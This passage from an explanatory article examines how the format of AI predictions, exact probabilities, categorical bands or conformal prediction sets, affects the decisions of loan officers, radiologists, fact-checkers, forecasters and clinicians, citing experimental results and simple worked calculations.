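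The guarantee also holds only on average. If a fifth of patients have ringworm, the lists could be right for 90% of the other patients and 40% of those with ringworm and still meet the 80% target. The guarantee no longer holds if new patients differ from the old ones, for example because ringworm has started to spread at a local school. The same method produces ranges for quantities. If 80% of past LD50 predictions were within a factor of four of the true value, the range for a new chemical runs from a quarter of the prediction to four times the prediction.

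Experiments with people have had mixed results. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), Cresswell, Sui and colleagues gave some people conformal sets and others lists of a fixed length with the same guarantee. The people with conformal sets were more accurate. They may have used the length of a list to judge when to be careful, or simply benefited from shorter lists in easy cases. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), Zhang, Hullman and colleagues compared conformal sets with the model's single best guess and with a fixed number of top guesses. On easy pictures, people did no better with the sets, and sometimes did worse. The sets, especially short ones, had some advantage on pictures unlike those the model was trained on.

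*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, a later study by Cresswell and colleagues, found that people's decisions became more unequal between groups when the sets were made right equally often for every group, which is an obvious way to repair the average guarantee. Groups that are difficult for the model need longer lists to reach the same guarantee, and longer lists help less. These experiments, like the one with blurred pictures in the previous section, did not test experts doing their own jobs, where a list of five diagnoses might also mean ordering five tests.

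### Detail on request

A designer who can't tell how much detail a reader will need can show a little first and let the reader click to see the rest. Zikmund-Fisher similarly distinguishes what people need to see initially from what they need to see eventually.

The Institute of Medicine's report describes a display of this kind already in use, a website where Americans compare health insurance plans. The first page gives each plan's likely yearly cost, the most it could cost, a rating out of five stars and whether the user's own doctors take part. People who want more detail can compare plans side by side, see the costs of a good and a bad year, or change how much each aspect of quality counts towards the stars. More than 60% of users choose a plan from the first page. Robert Krughoff, whose organisation built the site, accepts that quite different plans can get the same number of stars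 and that similar plans can get different numbers, but says that people forced into too much detail lose interest.

The order in which people see information also matters. Krughoff criticises a rival design that asks users about their preferences first and then removes the plans that don't match. Someone who rejects high deductibles at the start may never see a plan that would have saved them thousands of dollars. A lender's software that hid every "low" applicant until the officer asked for them would have the same fault.

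A category still affects people when the precise number is shown beside it. Darren DeWalt, a doctor at the same workshop, described a calculator at his clinic that shows a patient's cardiovascular risk in red when it reaches 10%. Patients at 9% are less motivated to act than patients at 10%, although both can read the figure and there is little practical difference between the two risks.

Most people seem to want the number included. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* found that in 10 of 12 samples, most participants preferred numbers, either alone or with words. But Ancker and colleagues found no strong evidence that patients have stable preferences between words, numbers and pictures.

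In *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, Quan and Chin (2026) varied how much detail people got while they were still gathering information. Participants chose between two options, such as two flats or two medicines, by revealing one fact at a time until they felt ready to decide. Some had a chatbot that summarised their notes, giving either the gist, meaning the main differences between the options, or a "verbatim" version that kept the details. In two studies with 54 people each, those with a chatbot chose better and felt more confident, especially when important facts came up in no particular order.

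In the first study, detailed and gist summaries led to about equal accuracy, but the type of summary seemed to affect how long people searched. When the most useful facts came late, 12 of the 15 people with detailed summaries kept searching after it had stopped being worthwhile, compared with 14 of the 22 with gist summaries. That difference could easily be due to chance. Quan and Chin suggest that software should adjust the level of detail to how uncertain the situation is. The summaries covered notes that people had typed themselves, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether to show a prediction as 63% or "medium".

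Experts may need different kinds and amounts of information at different moments. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) observed six intensive care teams for *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, then asked 25 physicians to think aloud while deciding how to treat complex sepsis cases. The physicians saw various combinations of eight kinds of AI information, including unusual features of the case, what other doctors had done for similar patients, and a recommended plan. On one screen, they could select a plan and see the estimated risk that the patient would need a second drug under that plan.

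Each kind of information affected the physicians' reasoning differently. Some helped them resolve contradictions in a case, while others made them consider alternatives or settle on a plan. They valued information that was new to them and suited their task at the time. This supports letting physicians call up different information as a case develops. But a study in which physicians think aloud is much better at showing how they use information than whether their patients would do well.

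Adjustable displays can also distract people. Zikmund-Fisher and his colleagues built an animated tool to help people understand the risks of a treatment, but users became so absorbed in the controls that they overlooked the risks. *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability* reviews experiments with the public and reaches the conclusion in its title. Experts who use the same controls every day would presumably stop noticing them, but a doctor with two minutes per patient may never open the second layer.

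### The cost of choosing

Fitting the format to the decision takes more work than using a standard display. A hospital with thirty models would need somebody to find out, for each one, who reads its predictions, what they decide and what they already know, and to do this again whenever a guideline changed. A badly fitted format can also cancel the model's benefit, as the badly placed cut-offs did in the loan experiment.

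Fitting the format to the decision also makes practice less uniform. A nurse who moves between wards might see "high" on one, 28% on another and a list of diagnoses on a third. A surgeon cannot compare the risk of an operation with the risk of waiting if a screen gives the first as "22 in 100" and the second as "medium". Trevena and colleagues recognise this problem and advise designers to keep the format consistent within a document as well as suiting it to the task.

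Supporters can answer part of this objection by pointing to pesticides. Everyone who picks up a container sees the same few words, while those who assess the risk to wildlife all work with doses. The format differs only between people who make different decisions. The designer also chooses a format once for each decision, not for each user, and can produce most of the coarser formats from the same stored value.

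This answer doesn't cover personal cut-offs or screens that each expert can adjust. With those, a consultant who gets a phone call about a patient at "medium" risk would have to ask what "medium" means on the caller's screen. The hospital would also need to record what each doctor saw to investigate a mistake later.

Fitting the format to the decision gives the least guidance when one person uses one estimate for many decisions, as GPs do with QRISK. Doing this for every decision would fill the screen with versions of the same estimate, so the GP would probably be better off with the number and a note of the thresholds.

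## How much is lost when a value becomes a category

Blackwell's theorem implies that a reader who reasons correctly does at least as well with an exact value as with a band, but the difference could be large or negligible. In one large study, members of the public who checked facts with a model's help did as well with three bands as with exact probabilities. In another, rounding forecasts of world events into three bands made the best forecasters' predictions much less accurate.

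### Predicting the effect of a display

Agarwal and colleagues, who ran the fact-checking study, wanted to predict how well people would do with many different displays without testing each one. Their method uses a function V(x), the chance that a person classifies a case correctly after seeing a calibrated probability of x. For example, V(0.81) was about 0.79 in their experiment, so people who saw that a statement had an 81% chance of being true classified it correctly about 79% of the time.

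The shape of V determines whether bands do harm. Suppose the model gives 42 of 100 statements a probability of 24% and the other 58 a probability of 81%. According to the measured curve, people who see these values judge 73% of the first group and 79% of the second correctly, or about 76% overall. If they see only the average for all 100 statements, 57%, they judge 64% correctly.

Merging the two groups reduces accuracy because V is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the curve never passes below it. If a band contains a share w of cases at x₁ and the rest at x₂, convexity means that

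wV(x₁) + (1 − w)V(x₂) ≥ V(wx₁ + (1 − w)x₂).

The left side is people's accuracy when they see the two values, and the right side is their accuracy when they see only the average. If V is convex, merging values never improves accuracy, so it is best to show the exact value. If V is a straight line across a band, the two sides are equal, and merging the values in that band loses no accuracy.

V can be concave instead of convex if people stop making an effort when a prediction looks confident, and hiding some detail then improves accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment in which more precise AI output reduced recruiters' effort by nearly 40% and lowered overall accuracy.

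The method also relies on the strong assumption that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. They would have to do equally well with "57%" whether the model computed that value for the statement or it is the average of a wide band.

### Three bands for checking facts

In July 2024, 1,501 American adults each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. About 65% of the statements were true. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, had estimated each statement's probability of being true without using the internet, and the researchers had calibrated its estimates. Participants saw the exact estimate and a link to a Google search, and could use any other source. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and had a chance to win another $20, which increased with the accuracy of their own probability estimates.

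V was lowest near the middle, at 62% for statements the model gave a 50% probability, and rose towards both ends. A statistical test did not reject the hypothesis that V is convex. Agarwal and colleagues then used the curve to find the three bands that should work best, with cut-offs at 40% and 68%. The screen showed each band as its average probability (24%, 57% or 81%) rather than as a word such as "uncertain", so the experiment tests the loss of detail separately from any confusion over words.

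The curve predicted that people would be right 67.3% of the time with no AI output, 73.2% with three bands and 73.5% with the exact value. The bands therefore keep about 95% of the gain from showing the exact value (5.9 of 6.2 percentage points). The loss is small because the measured curve is close to three straight lines, one for each band.

In *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024) tested these predictions in September 2024 on 2,000 new participants, who each judged eight statements in each of five conditions. They added the bands to the registered design between the two stages, partly because a more complicated display would be a harder test of the method.

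| Who decides, and what people see | Expected from stage 1 | Found in stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People, no AI output | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People, three bands | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People, exact value | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Software decides clear cases, people see no AI output for the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| Software decides clear cases, people see the exact value for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |

The difference between the bands and the exact value was 0.2 points, with a margin of error of about 1 point. The exact value produced a gain of 3.4 points, which was smaller than expected, and the bands preserved all of it. Unaided people did better than predicted, probably because the statements the model was confident about were also slightly easier for people. In a comparison of only the first condition each participant saw, the bands were ahead by 2.2 points, though this could be due to chance.

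The conditions of this experiment favoured bands. The researchers had tens of thousands of earlier judgments to help them choose the cut-offs, and both kinds of error counted equally, so the decision threshold was 50%. A doctor who treats patients once their risk reaches 10% would learn very little from these bands, because all three averages are above 10%.

The bands also saved no more time than the exact value. Participants took about 45 seconds per statement with either, compared with 48 seconds without AI output. They consulted outside sources for 63% of statements when they saw the exact value and 69% without AI output. Effort fell mostly where the model was confident. In stage 1, people spent about 40% less time on a statement that the model put at 100% than on one it put at 50%. The reduced effort did little harm to the evidence they gathered themselves, except on statements that the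 model put below 25%. On those, that evidence alone would have given the right answer about 3 percentage points less often.

### Leaving the clear cases to the software

If a calibrated model gives a statement a 90% chance of being true, someone who always follows the model will be right 90% of the time. More generally, if the model's estimate is x, following it gives an accuracy of x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Participants did worse than this when the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, even though they could see it. Between those values they did better than the model. At 50%, for example, they were right 62% of the time.

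The best policy was therefore to have the software decide the clear cases and leave the rest to people. This was 74.9% accurate, compared with 73.3% for the model alone and 72.3% for people who saw every exact value and made every decision. When the software decided the clear cases, showing people its estimates for the others added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. Most of the benefit of showing exact values had come from the clear cases, which people didn't need to review.

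According to Agarwal and colleagues, participants made most of their mistakes in using the estimates because they were overconfident in their own evidence. They calculate that removing this overconfidence would have improved accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight participants gave the model would have added only 0.1.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that exaggerating the model's estimates, for example by showing 100% whenever the true figure is 75% or more, would improve accuracy only while people took the exaggerated figures at face value. Accuracy would then be 74.7%, compared with 73.5% when people see the exact values. Once people learned what the figures meant, it would fall to 73.3%, because they could no longer tell apart the estimates above 75%.

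As models improve, having people make every decision sacrifices more accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, classified 86.4% of a sample of the same statements correctly when it could search the web. Its true accuracy is probably higher, since 12 of the 20 apparent errors that the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the database. If people respond to Sol's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's, they would be right 83.0% of the time when they saw the exact value and made every decision. Under the best policy, people would decide only 13.9% of statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and accuracy would be 86.7%. Having people make every decision would therefore lower accuracy much more than replacing exact values with three bands did in the experiment.

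### Why the loan specialists did better with a category

In the loan experiment, specialists were 4 percentage points more accurate with a yes or no at a cut-off of 50 than with the exact score. The result most likely differs from the fact-checking one because the loan specialists had no information beyond the model's, while the fact-checkers could look things up. The fact-checkers' unaided estimates were only weakly correlated with the model's (0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones).

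Agarwal and colleagues' data support this explanation. They calculated which display would be best if the goal were for people to agree with the model, as it effectively was in the loan experiment. V then measures agreement instead of accuracy and is no longer convex, and the best display is a yes or no with a cut-off at about 52%. For the same people, a category should therefore work better when the aim is to follow the model, and the exact value when they have something to add to its prediction. Nobody has tested whether fact-checkers follow the model more closely when shown a category.

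The two teams also make different assumptions about how people respond. Dreyfuss and Hoong assume that a higher score never makes a reader less favourable, while Agarwal and colleagues assume that only the probability on the screen matters. Dreyfuss and Hoong point out that this second assumption can fail when the person and the model rely on the same evidence.

In an extreme case, a person's evidence always leads to the same estimate as the model's. When the screen shows an exact value of 50%, the person can only guess and is right half the time. But if the 50% is the average of a band that contains only statements at 0% and 100%, the person can tell from their own evidence which kind each statement is, and is always right. A curve measured with exact values would therefore be a poor guide to how the loan specialists would do with bands.

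The participants' backgrounds could also matter, since the loan specialists were experienced professionals and the fact-checkers were members of the public. Agarwal and colleagues mention earlier research in which radiologists gave too little weight to AI predictions but were not overconfident in their own evidence. They suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice. This would fit the loan experiment, where the category mainly helped people who were underusing the model.

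The displays also differed. The loan specialists saw one of two messages, each in effect a recommendation, while the fact-checkers saw one of three probabilities, the middle of which (57%) was hardly a recommendation at all. Chance may also explain part of the difference in results, because the loan experiment had only about 1,500 decisions per display, compared with 16,000 in the second stage of the fact-checking study.

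One experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Loan specialists and members of the public would judge the same applications, half of which would include an interview that the model had not used. Each participant would see the model's predictions as exact values, sorted into two bands, or sorted into three. The bands would be shown either as average probabilities or as messages such as "above 50%".

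If overlapping knowledge explains the loan result, the advantage of categories should shrink or disappear for both specialists and the public when participants see the interview. If professional experience explains it, specialists should benefit more from categories than the public, with or without the interview. If the message matters, "above 50%" should work better than the average probability for the same band. If the number of bands matters, two should work better than three even when both displays use average probabilities.

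Such an experiment would need about 3,700 decisions with each display in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two displays, or more if some participants are much better than others. The interview experiments that Dreyfuss and Hoong have begun could settle the question about overlapping knowledge.

### Rounding forecasts of world events

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) measures how much information a forecast loses when it is rounded, whether or not a reader would have used that information. The data came from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. In the tournament, 1,832 volunteers made 888,328 forecasts between 2011 and 2015 on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The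 forecasts were people's own judgments rather than a model's output.

The researchers replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its band. With three equal bands, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. They then compared the forecasts' Brier scores before and after. For a yes-or-no question, this score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't.

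The table shows how much rounding increased the error. Superforecasters were the top 2% of forecasters in each year of the tournament.

| Bands | All forecasters, average | All forecasters, median | Superforecasters, average | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven, narrow at both ends | 0.7% | 0.9% | 6.1% | 1.7% |
| Seven equal | 1.9% | 1.2% | 40.4% | 10.2% |
| Three equal | 11.8% | 7.3% | 236.1% | 54.7% |
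| Two equal | 31.4% | 22.1% | 562.0% | 141.7% |

The average percentage increases in superforecasters' errors look large partly because those errors were small to begin with. Their median Brier score was 0.032, compared with 0.121 for all forecasters. An increase of 54.7% would raise it to about 0.05, which is still much better than the typical score. Even so, rounding removed the most information from superforecasters' predictions, which were also the most informative.

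A short calculation shows why. If a calibrated forecast of p becomes q after rounding, its expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The first part is the unavoidable uncertainty about the event, and the second is the error added by rounding. With three equal bands, a forecast of 40% becomes 50%, which raises the expected score from 0.24 to 0.25, or about 4%. A forecast of 2% becomes 16.7%, which more than doubles the expected score, from about 0.020 to 0.041. Rounding superforecasters' forecasts reduced their accuracy very little near 50% and far more near 0% or 100%.

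For ordinary forecasters, rounding the most extreme forecasts into seven equal bands slightly improved the median score. Many of these forecasters were presumably overconfident, so moving a forecast from 1% to 7% corrected an error. This resembles the argument that categories can offset people's mistakes in reading estimates, but here the mistakes were in the estimates themselves.

Superforecasters could reliably use about 11 bands on average. Forecasters with an hour's training in probability could reliably make finer distinctions than those without it, as could those who worked in teams compared with those who worked alone. Among forecasters of similar skill, education and mathematical ability made no detectable difference.

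The forecasting results seem to contradict the fact-checking experiment, but the two studies used different measures. Fact-checkers only had to answer true or false, and they should answer "false" whether the probability is 2% or 17%, while the Brier score penalises the difference. That can't be the whole explanation, because the probabilities that fact-checkers stated were also about as close to the truth with the bands as with the exact value. They gave too much weight to their own evidence when they combined it with the model's estimate, so some of the detail in the exact value may have been lost anyway.

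Friedman and colleagues probably underestimate how much is lost when a forecaster uses words instead of numbers, because their method assumes that every reader takes a phrase to mean the midpoint of its band. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but they told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". He took this to mean that the odds were favourable.

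### Where the losses fall

Bands distort cases near a cut-off the most. In the fact-checking experiment, a statement at 67% appeared as 57% and one at 68% appeared as 81%. Suppose a reader has separate evidence that halves the odds that each statement is true. The reader should end up at about 50% for the first and 52% for the second, but would reach 40% and 68% by starting from the displayed values. If cases are spread evenly across a band of width w and the screen shows the midpoint, the squared error averages w²/12 but is three times as large, w²/4, at the edges.

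Losses can also be large when a band combines a few very high values with many moderate ones. Suppose a hospital labels every patient whose risk of deterioration is 30% or more as "high", and that 95 of these patients are at 35% and five are at 90%. The ward has five beds with constant monitoring. A doctor who sees the exact values gives the beds to the five patients at 90%, of whom four or five will probably deteriorate. A doctor who sees only "high", and has no other information, will on average choose about two patients who deteriorate. Showing the band's average risk, 38%, wouldn't help the doctor choose, because it is the same for all 100 patients.

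Jeffrey Friedman, the forecasting paper's lead author, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that precision had improved accuracy especially for very rare events. Separate narrow bands for the most extreme values recover much of the accuracy lost with broad categories. In the forecasting data, superforecasters' average loss was 6.1% with seven bands that were narrow at both ends, compared with 40.4% with seven equal bands. But if a model predicts 90% for only a few patients, the hospital will need a long time to find out whether that figure is calibrated.

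Bands can also affect groups differently, even when the cut-offs are the same for everyone. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) studies this with a mathematical model. Two applicants with the same true score are equally good prospects whichever group they belong to, but one group is disadvantaged, meaning that the higher the score, the smaller that group's share of the applicants with that score.

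For example, suppose a lender's "medium" band contains 100 applicants from each group, all with a repayment probability of either 65% or 50%.

| Group | Applicants at 65% | Applicants at 50% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged | 60 | 40 | 59% |
| Disadvantaged | 30 | 70 | 54.5% |

The lender's decision threshold is 55%. An officer who sees the exact values approves everyone at 65% and has no reason to consider group membership. If the officer sees only "medium", they can predict better on average by considering group membership. They would then approve all 100 advantaged applicants and decline all 100 disadvantaged ones, including 30 who are as likely to repay as anyone in the band. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that any grouping that merges different scores and treats both groups alike creates this incentive.

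They also prove that a more detailed ranking can always improve on such a grouping in both accuracy and fairness, where fairness means the share of accepted applicants who come from the disadvantaged group. Suppose the lender can make only 30 loans. Choosing at random from the band gives about 15 loans to each group, and 57% of the borrowers repay. Choosing the 30 disadvantaged applicants with a 65% chance of repaying raises both the disadvantaged group's share and the repayment rate. But this ranking uses group membership, which the law forbids in some settings.

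Exact values alone do not always help the disadvantaged group. An officer who did not know applicants' groups and saw only "medium" would approve all 200 applicants, half of them disadvantaged. With exact values, the same officer would approve 90, a third of them disadvantaged. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a similar example in which ranking people by their exact scores admits a smaller share of the disadvantaged group than a simpler rule does.

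These results are theorems that assume group membership doesn't matter once the true score is known. They don't show how often real officers would act on the incentive. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a large field experiment on rules that stopped employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. Racial gaps in callbacks grew after the rules took effect, which could mean that employers had begun to substitute race for the missing information. However, those rules removed a fact from the application rather than merging scores into bands.

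## Whether experts use the extra precision

Replacing a precise value with a broad category loses something useful only if the expert would have used the extra detail. Loan specialists who saw an exact score gave it too little weight. Utrecht anaesthetists who saw a probability without a recommendation changed what they prescribed, but their patients did not clearly benefit. People who misuse a number may only lose its benefit, but some mistakes leave them worse off than if they had never seen it.

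### Too little weight, too much, and the same evidence twice

An expert who sees a model's estimate has to combine it with their own. Suppose the expert's own odds are o, and the model's estimate, properly interpreted, should multiply them by k. Economists often describe what people actually do as

final odds = oᵈ × kᵇ

where d is the weight people give their own view and b is the weight they give the model's. For someone who reasons correctly, both are 1.

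For example, if a radiologist thinks a patient has a 30% chance of pneumonia, and the model's estimate should multiply the odds by six, the right conclusion is 72%. A radiologist who gives the model only a quarter of the weight it deserves will reach 40%, and one who gives it twice the weight it deserves will reach 94%.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) prove in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that giving the model too little weight is otherwise harmless. The expert's estimate moves in the right direction but not far enough, so if it crosses the decision threshold, the correct estimate would have crossed it too. Too much weight can do harm. Suppose a radiologist starts at 30% and the model's evidence should double the odds, which would raise the estimate to 46%. A radiologist who gives the evidence twice the weight it deserves will quadruple the odds instead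 and reach 63%. If the treatment threshold is 50%, they will treat a patient whom they would have rightly left untreated without the model.

Counting shared evidence twice can also do harm. In an example from *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, one patient in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and a model each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. After one flag, the probability of disease is 6.5%. If both flag the same patient for unrelated reasons, it is 83.1%. If both are reacting to the same shadow on an X-ray, the second flag adds nothing and the probability is still 6.5%, but a doctor who treats the flags as independent will believe it is 83.1%.

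Usually the overlap is only partial. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* measures it as λ, the share of the model's evidence that the expert already has, and works out the consequences for estimating a quantity when errors follow a bell curve. Let c be what everyone knows beforehand, h what the expert's evidence adds and m what the model's evidence adds. Each is one divided by a variance, so a larger figure means better information. An expert who ignores the overlap then has an average squared error of

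1/T + 2λm/T², where T = c + h + m.

Without the model, the error is 1/(c + h). If λ is below one half, the model always helps, even though the expert misuses it. If λ is above one half, the model helps only when

m > (2λ − 1)(c + h),

so a weak model does harm and a strong one does not. The table gives the errors when λ is 60% and c and h are both 1.

| | Weak model (m = 0.2) | Strong model (m = 1) |
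|---|---|---|
| Expert without the model | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Expert who ignores the overlap | 0.504 | 0.467 |
| Expert who allows for the overlap | 0.492 | 0.444 |

### What radiologists did with probabilities

Before working on the fact-checking study, Agarwal and Moehring ran a radiology experiment with two other researchers and first circulated the results in 2023. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. CheXpert, a model trained on about 224,000 X-rays, used only the X-ray to estimate the probability that each patient had each of several abnormalities. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the model's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both, and then gave their own probabilities. They had already read about the model's past performance and seen its output for 50 example patients.

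Most of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the answers with the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists. By that standard, the model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw the model's probabilities, their own estimates moved about 18% closer to the model's but became no more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, however, reduced their error by 4%, so they had useful information that the model lacked.

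Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. Radiologists did better with the model when its probability was close to zero and worse when it was in the middle of the scale. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that radiologists gave a weight of 0.26 to the model's evidence and 0.88 to their own view. Giving the model's evidence too little weight can't by itself make radiologists less accurate, so the researchers looked for another mistake. The best-fitting explanation was that radiologists also ignored the overlap between the information in their own reading and in the model's prediction, which were based on the same X-ray.

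Ignoring the overlap can even move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 20% of patients have a condition, and the model gives one patient a 40% chance of having it. If the model usually gives 60% to X-rays that look this bad to the radiologist, the radiologist should lower their estimate. A radiologist who ignored the overlap would raise it, because 40% is higher than 20%. The table groups the radiologists' assessments by what ignoring the overlap would do to the model's evidence. The error is the gap between a radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict, which is counted as 0% or 100%.

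| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of assessments | Change in error with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the evidence look no stronger than it is | 25.1% | −9.5 points |
| Makes the evidence look stronger than it is | 52.4% | +3.2 points |
| Reverses the evidence | 22.5% | +4.2 points |

According to Agarwal and colleagues, these habits mean that most cases should go either to the model alone or to a radiologist who hasn't seen its output. But CheXpert dates from 2019, and *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, 2023), one of the project's two registrations, lists the trial dates as January to May 2022. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about how professionals combine a probability with their own judgement than about what today's software could add.

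The study also had no condition in which radiologists saw a category. A label such as "medium" would have come from the same X-ray, so it would have overlapped with their own reading just as much. The loan experiment suggests that a well-placed cut-off can offset the resulting errors, but a band described in words may make them worse. *Combining Forecasts From Advisors*, by Strueder and Windschitl, describes research by Mislavsky and Gaertig in which people drew more extreme conclusions from two verbal forecasts than from two numerical ones. A doctor who thinks a disease is "likely" and sees "likely" on the screen might conclude that it is very likely, but a doctor who estimates 65% and sees 65% might stay at 65%.

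People also seem to give an AI's advice too little weight when it isn't an exact value. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) compares the radiologists with participants who received a qualitative recommendation from an AI instead of a probability. Both groups kept giving weight to their own first assessment, although the AI was often more accurate than people. In the newer experiment, people gave the AI more weight if they thought it was accurate, and less if they were confident in themselves.

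### Experts who know how good they are

About half of the radiologists (48%) improved with the model. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) reanalyses the data on all 227 to find out who benefited, comparing each radiologist's average confidence with their accuracy. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more from the model. An earlier experiment in which members of the public classified images found the same pattern. This makes sense because someone who knows how often they are wrong can better judge when to defer to the model. But neither result shows that correcting a radiologist's confidence would make the model more useful to them.

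In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), 11 radiologists assessed brain tumours with and without a model. With the model's support, they were more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong. The gap in accuracy between their high-confidence and low-confidence answers roughly doubled, from about 16 percentage points to 33. This is encouraging, but the sample was small and the study did not compare exact values with bands.

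*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) compares probabilities with categories, using 300 novices who learned to recognise cancerous blood cells. They first practised with feedback, then with the output of a model that was 94% accurate, and finally took a test without either. Some novices saw the model's original probabilities, which were often too cautious, and others saw recalibrated probabilities, which were often close to 0% or 100%. A third group saw only categories. The main result was that the poorly calibrated probabilities improved the novices' own calibration. Perhaps the cautious probabilities showed them which cells were hard to classify, while the recalibrated ones showed little more about this than a yes or no would.

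The novices took the test without the model, so the test measured what they had learned about their own judgement. The result therefore doesn't justify showing experts miscalibrated numbers when they make decisions.

### One positive test and 874 doctors

Doctors find it difficult to combine probabilities even when the pieces of information don't overlap. Ben-Shlomo, Collin and colleagues tested this in *Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation* (2015), a randomised trial with 874 doctors, 92% of whom practised in the UK. The doctors read about a patient who had a 50% chance of an invented disease, "Green syndrome", and then tested positive. The test detects 60% of people with the disease and wrongly flags 10% of people without it. Out of 1,000 similar patients, 300 with the disease and 50 without it would test positive, so the patient's chance of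 having it after the positive test is 300/350, or 86%.

Each doctor saw the test's accuracy in a short text, either alone or with one of three graphical aids. A nomogram has three scales, and drawing a straight line across them gives the new probability. A probability-modifying plot has a curve that shows the new probability for any starting probability. A frequency tree shows what would happen to 1,000 patients.

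| Format | Gave the right probability | Would treat the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 11.8% | 55.7% |
| Nomogram | 25.8% | 57.7% |
| Probability-modifying plot | 39.9% | 65.1% |
| Frequency tree | 35.3% | 64.3% |

The plot and the tree helped a lot, but most doctors still gave the wrong answer. Of those with the tree, 84% correctly read from it that 300 patients with the disease would test positive, so most of their mistakes came in the last step. Doctors with the plot were more likely to treat than those with text alone. This difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for each doctor's probability estimate, so the plot probably changed decisions by changing those estimates.

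All four groups had enough information to calculate the 86% probability, but nobody was shown it. A predictive model can do that calculation, so the trial supports showing the finished probability instead of the figures needed to calculate it. The trial is less reassuring about how experts would adjust that probability, because a doctor who sees 86% and then notices a symptom the model was never given has to do the same kind of calculation, usually without a plot.

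### Which disease, and how likely

A model's output can distinguish cases by which diseases a patient may have and by how probable each one is. For example, "84% malignant" gives a precise probability without naming the disease, while "melanoma or a harmless mole" names the possible conditions without giving their probabilities.

Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, showed that the level of detail matters. They asked 302 clinicians from 41 countries, over half of them qualified dermatologists, to diagnose pigmented patches of skin from photographs. The clinicians chose from seven diagnoses, three of them malignant or potentially so, first without help and then with one of several kinds of support. Some saw the model's probability for each of the seven diagnoses. Others saw a single probability that the patch was malignant,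 or a set of similar photographs with known diagnoses.

Clinicians' accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when they saw all seven probabilities, but it did not improve when they saw the single probability or the similar photographs. The photographs also took about 17 seconds to use, compared with 5 for the probabilities, and clinicians looked at fewer of them over time.

The single probability failed because it did not match the choice clinicians had to make. A clinician who learns that a patch is 84% likely to be malignant still has to choose between three diagnoses. Tschandl and colleagues suggest that the single figure may be useful for deciding whether to take a biopsy, which is a yes-or-no decision. Designers should therefore identify the options an expert is choosing between before deciding how many digits to show.

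The experiment does not establish that clinicians needed exact probabilities, because none of them saw a version that only ranked the seven diagnoses or labeled them "likely" and "unlikely". They did seem to pay some attention to the numbers. When the model disagreed with their first diagnosis, they were more likely to switch if the model gave its top diagnosis a much higher probability than theirs. A ranking alone would have hidden the size of that gap, although three or four probability bands might have conveyed most of it.

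These clinicians could also rely too heavily on the model. When the researchers swapped the probabilities so that a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis had the highest one, the median change in accuracy went from a gain of 9.5% to a loss of 6.3%, and even the most experienced clinicians did worse than they had alone. With the normal output, experts gained about 13% when they were unsure of their first answer and nothing when they were confident. Tschandl and colleagues conclude that confident experts should ignore the software. That is reasonable for these experts, who were usually right when they felt confident, but it would be poor advice for the overconfident fact-checkers.

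### When a calibrated number is still hard to use

A perfectly calibrated estimate can still mislead a sensible expert, because calibration holds on average across all cases with the same estimate, including both those that look promising to the expert and those that don't. The table shows how this can go wrong for a fictional loan officer with 100 applicants at each of two estimates.

| Model's estimate | Officer's own view | Applicants | Repaid on time |
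|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Favourable | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| 40% | Unfavourable | 80 | 24 (30%) |
| 60% | Favourable | 80 | 52 (65%) |
| 60% | Unfavourable | 20 | 8 (40%) |

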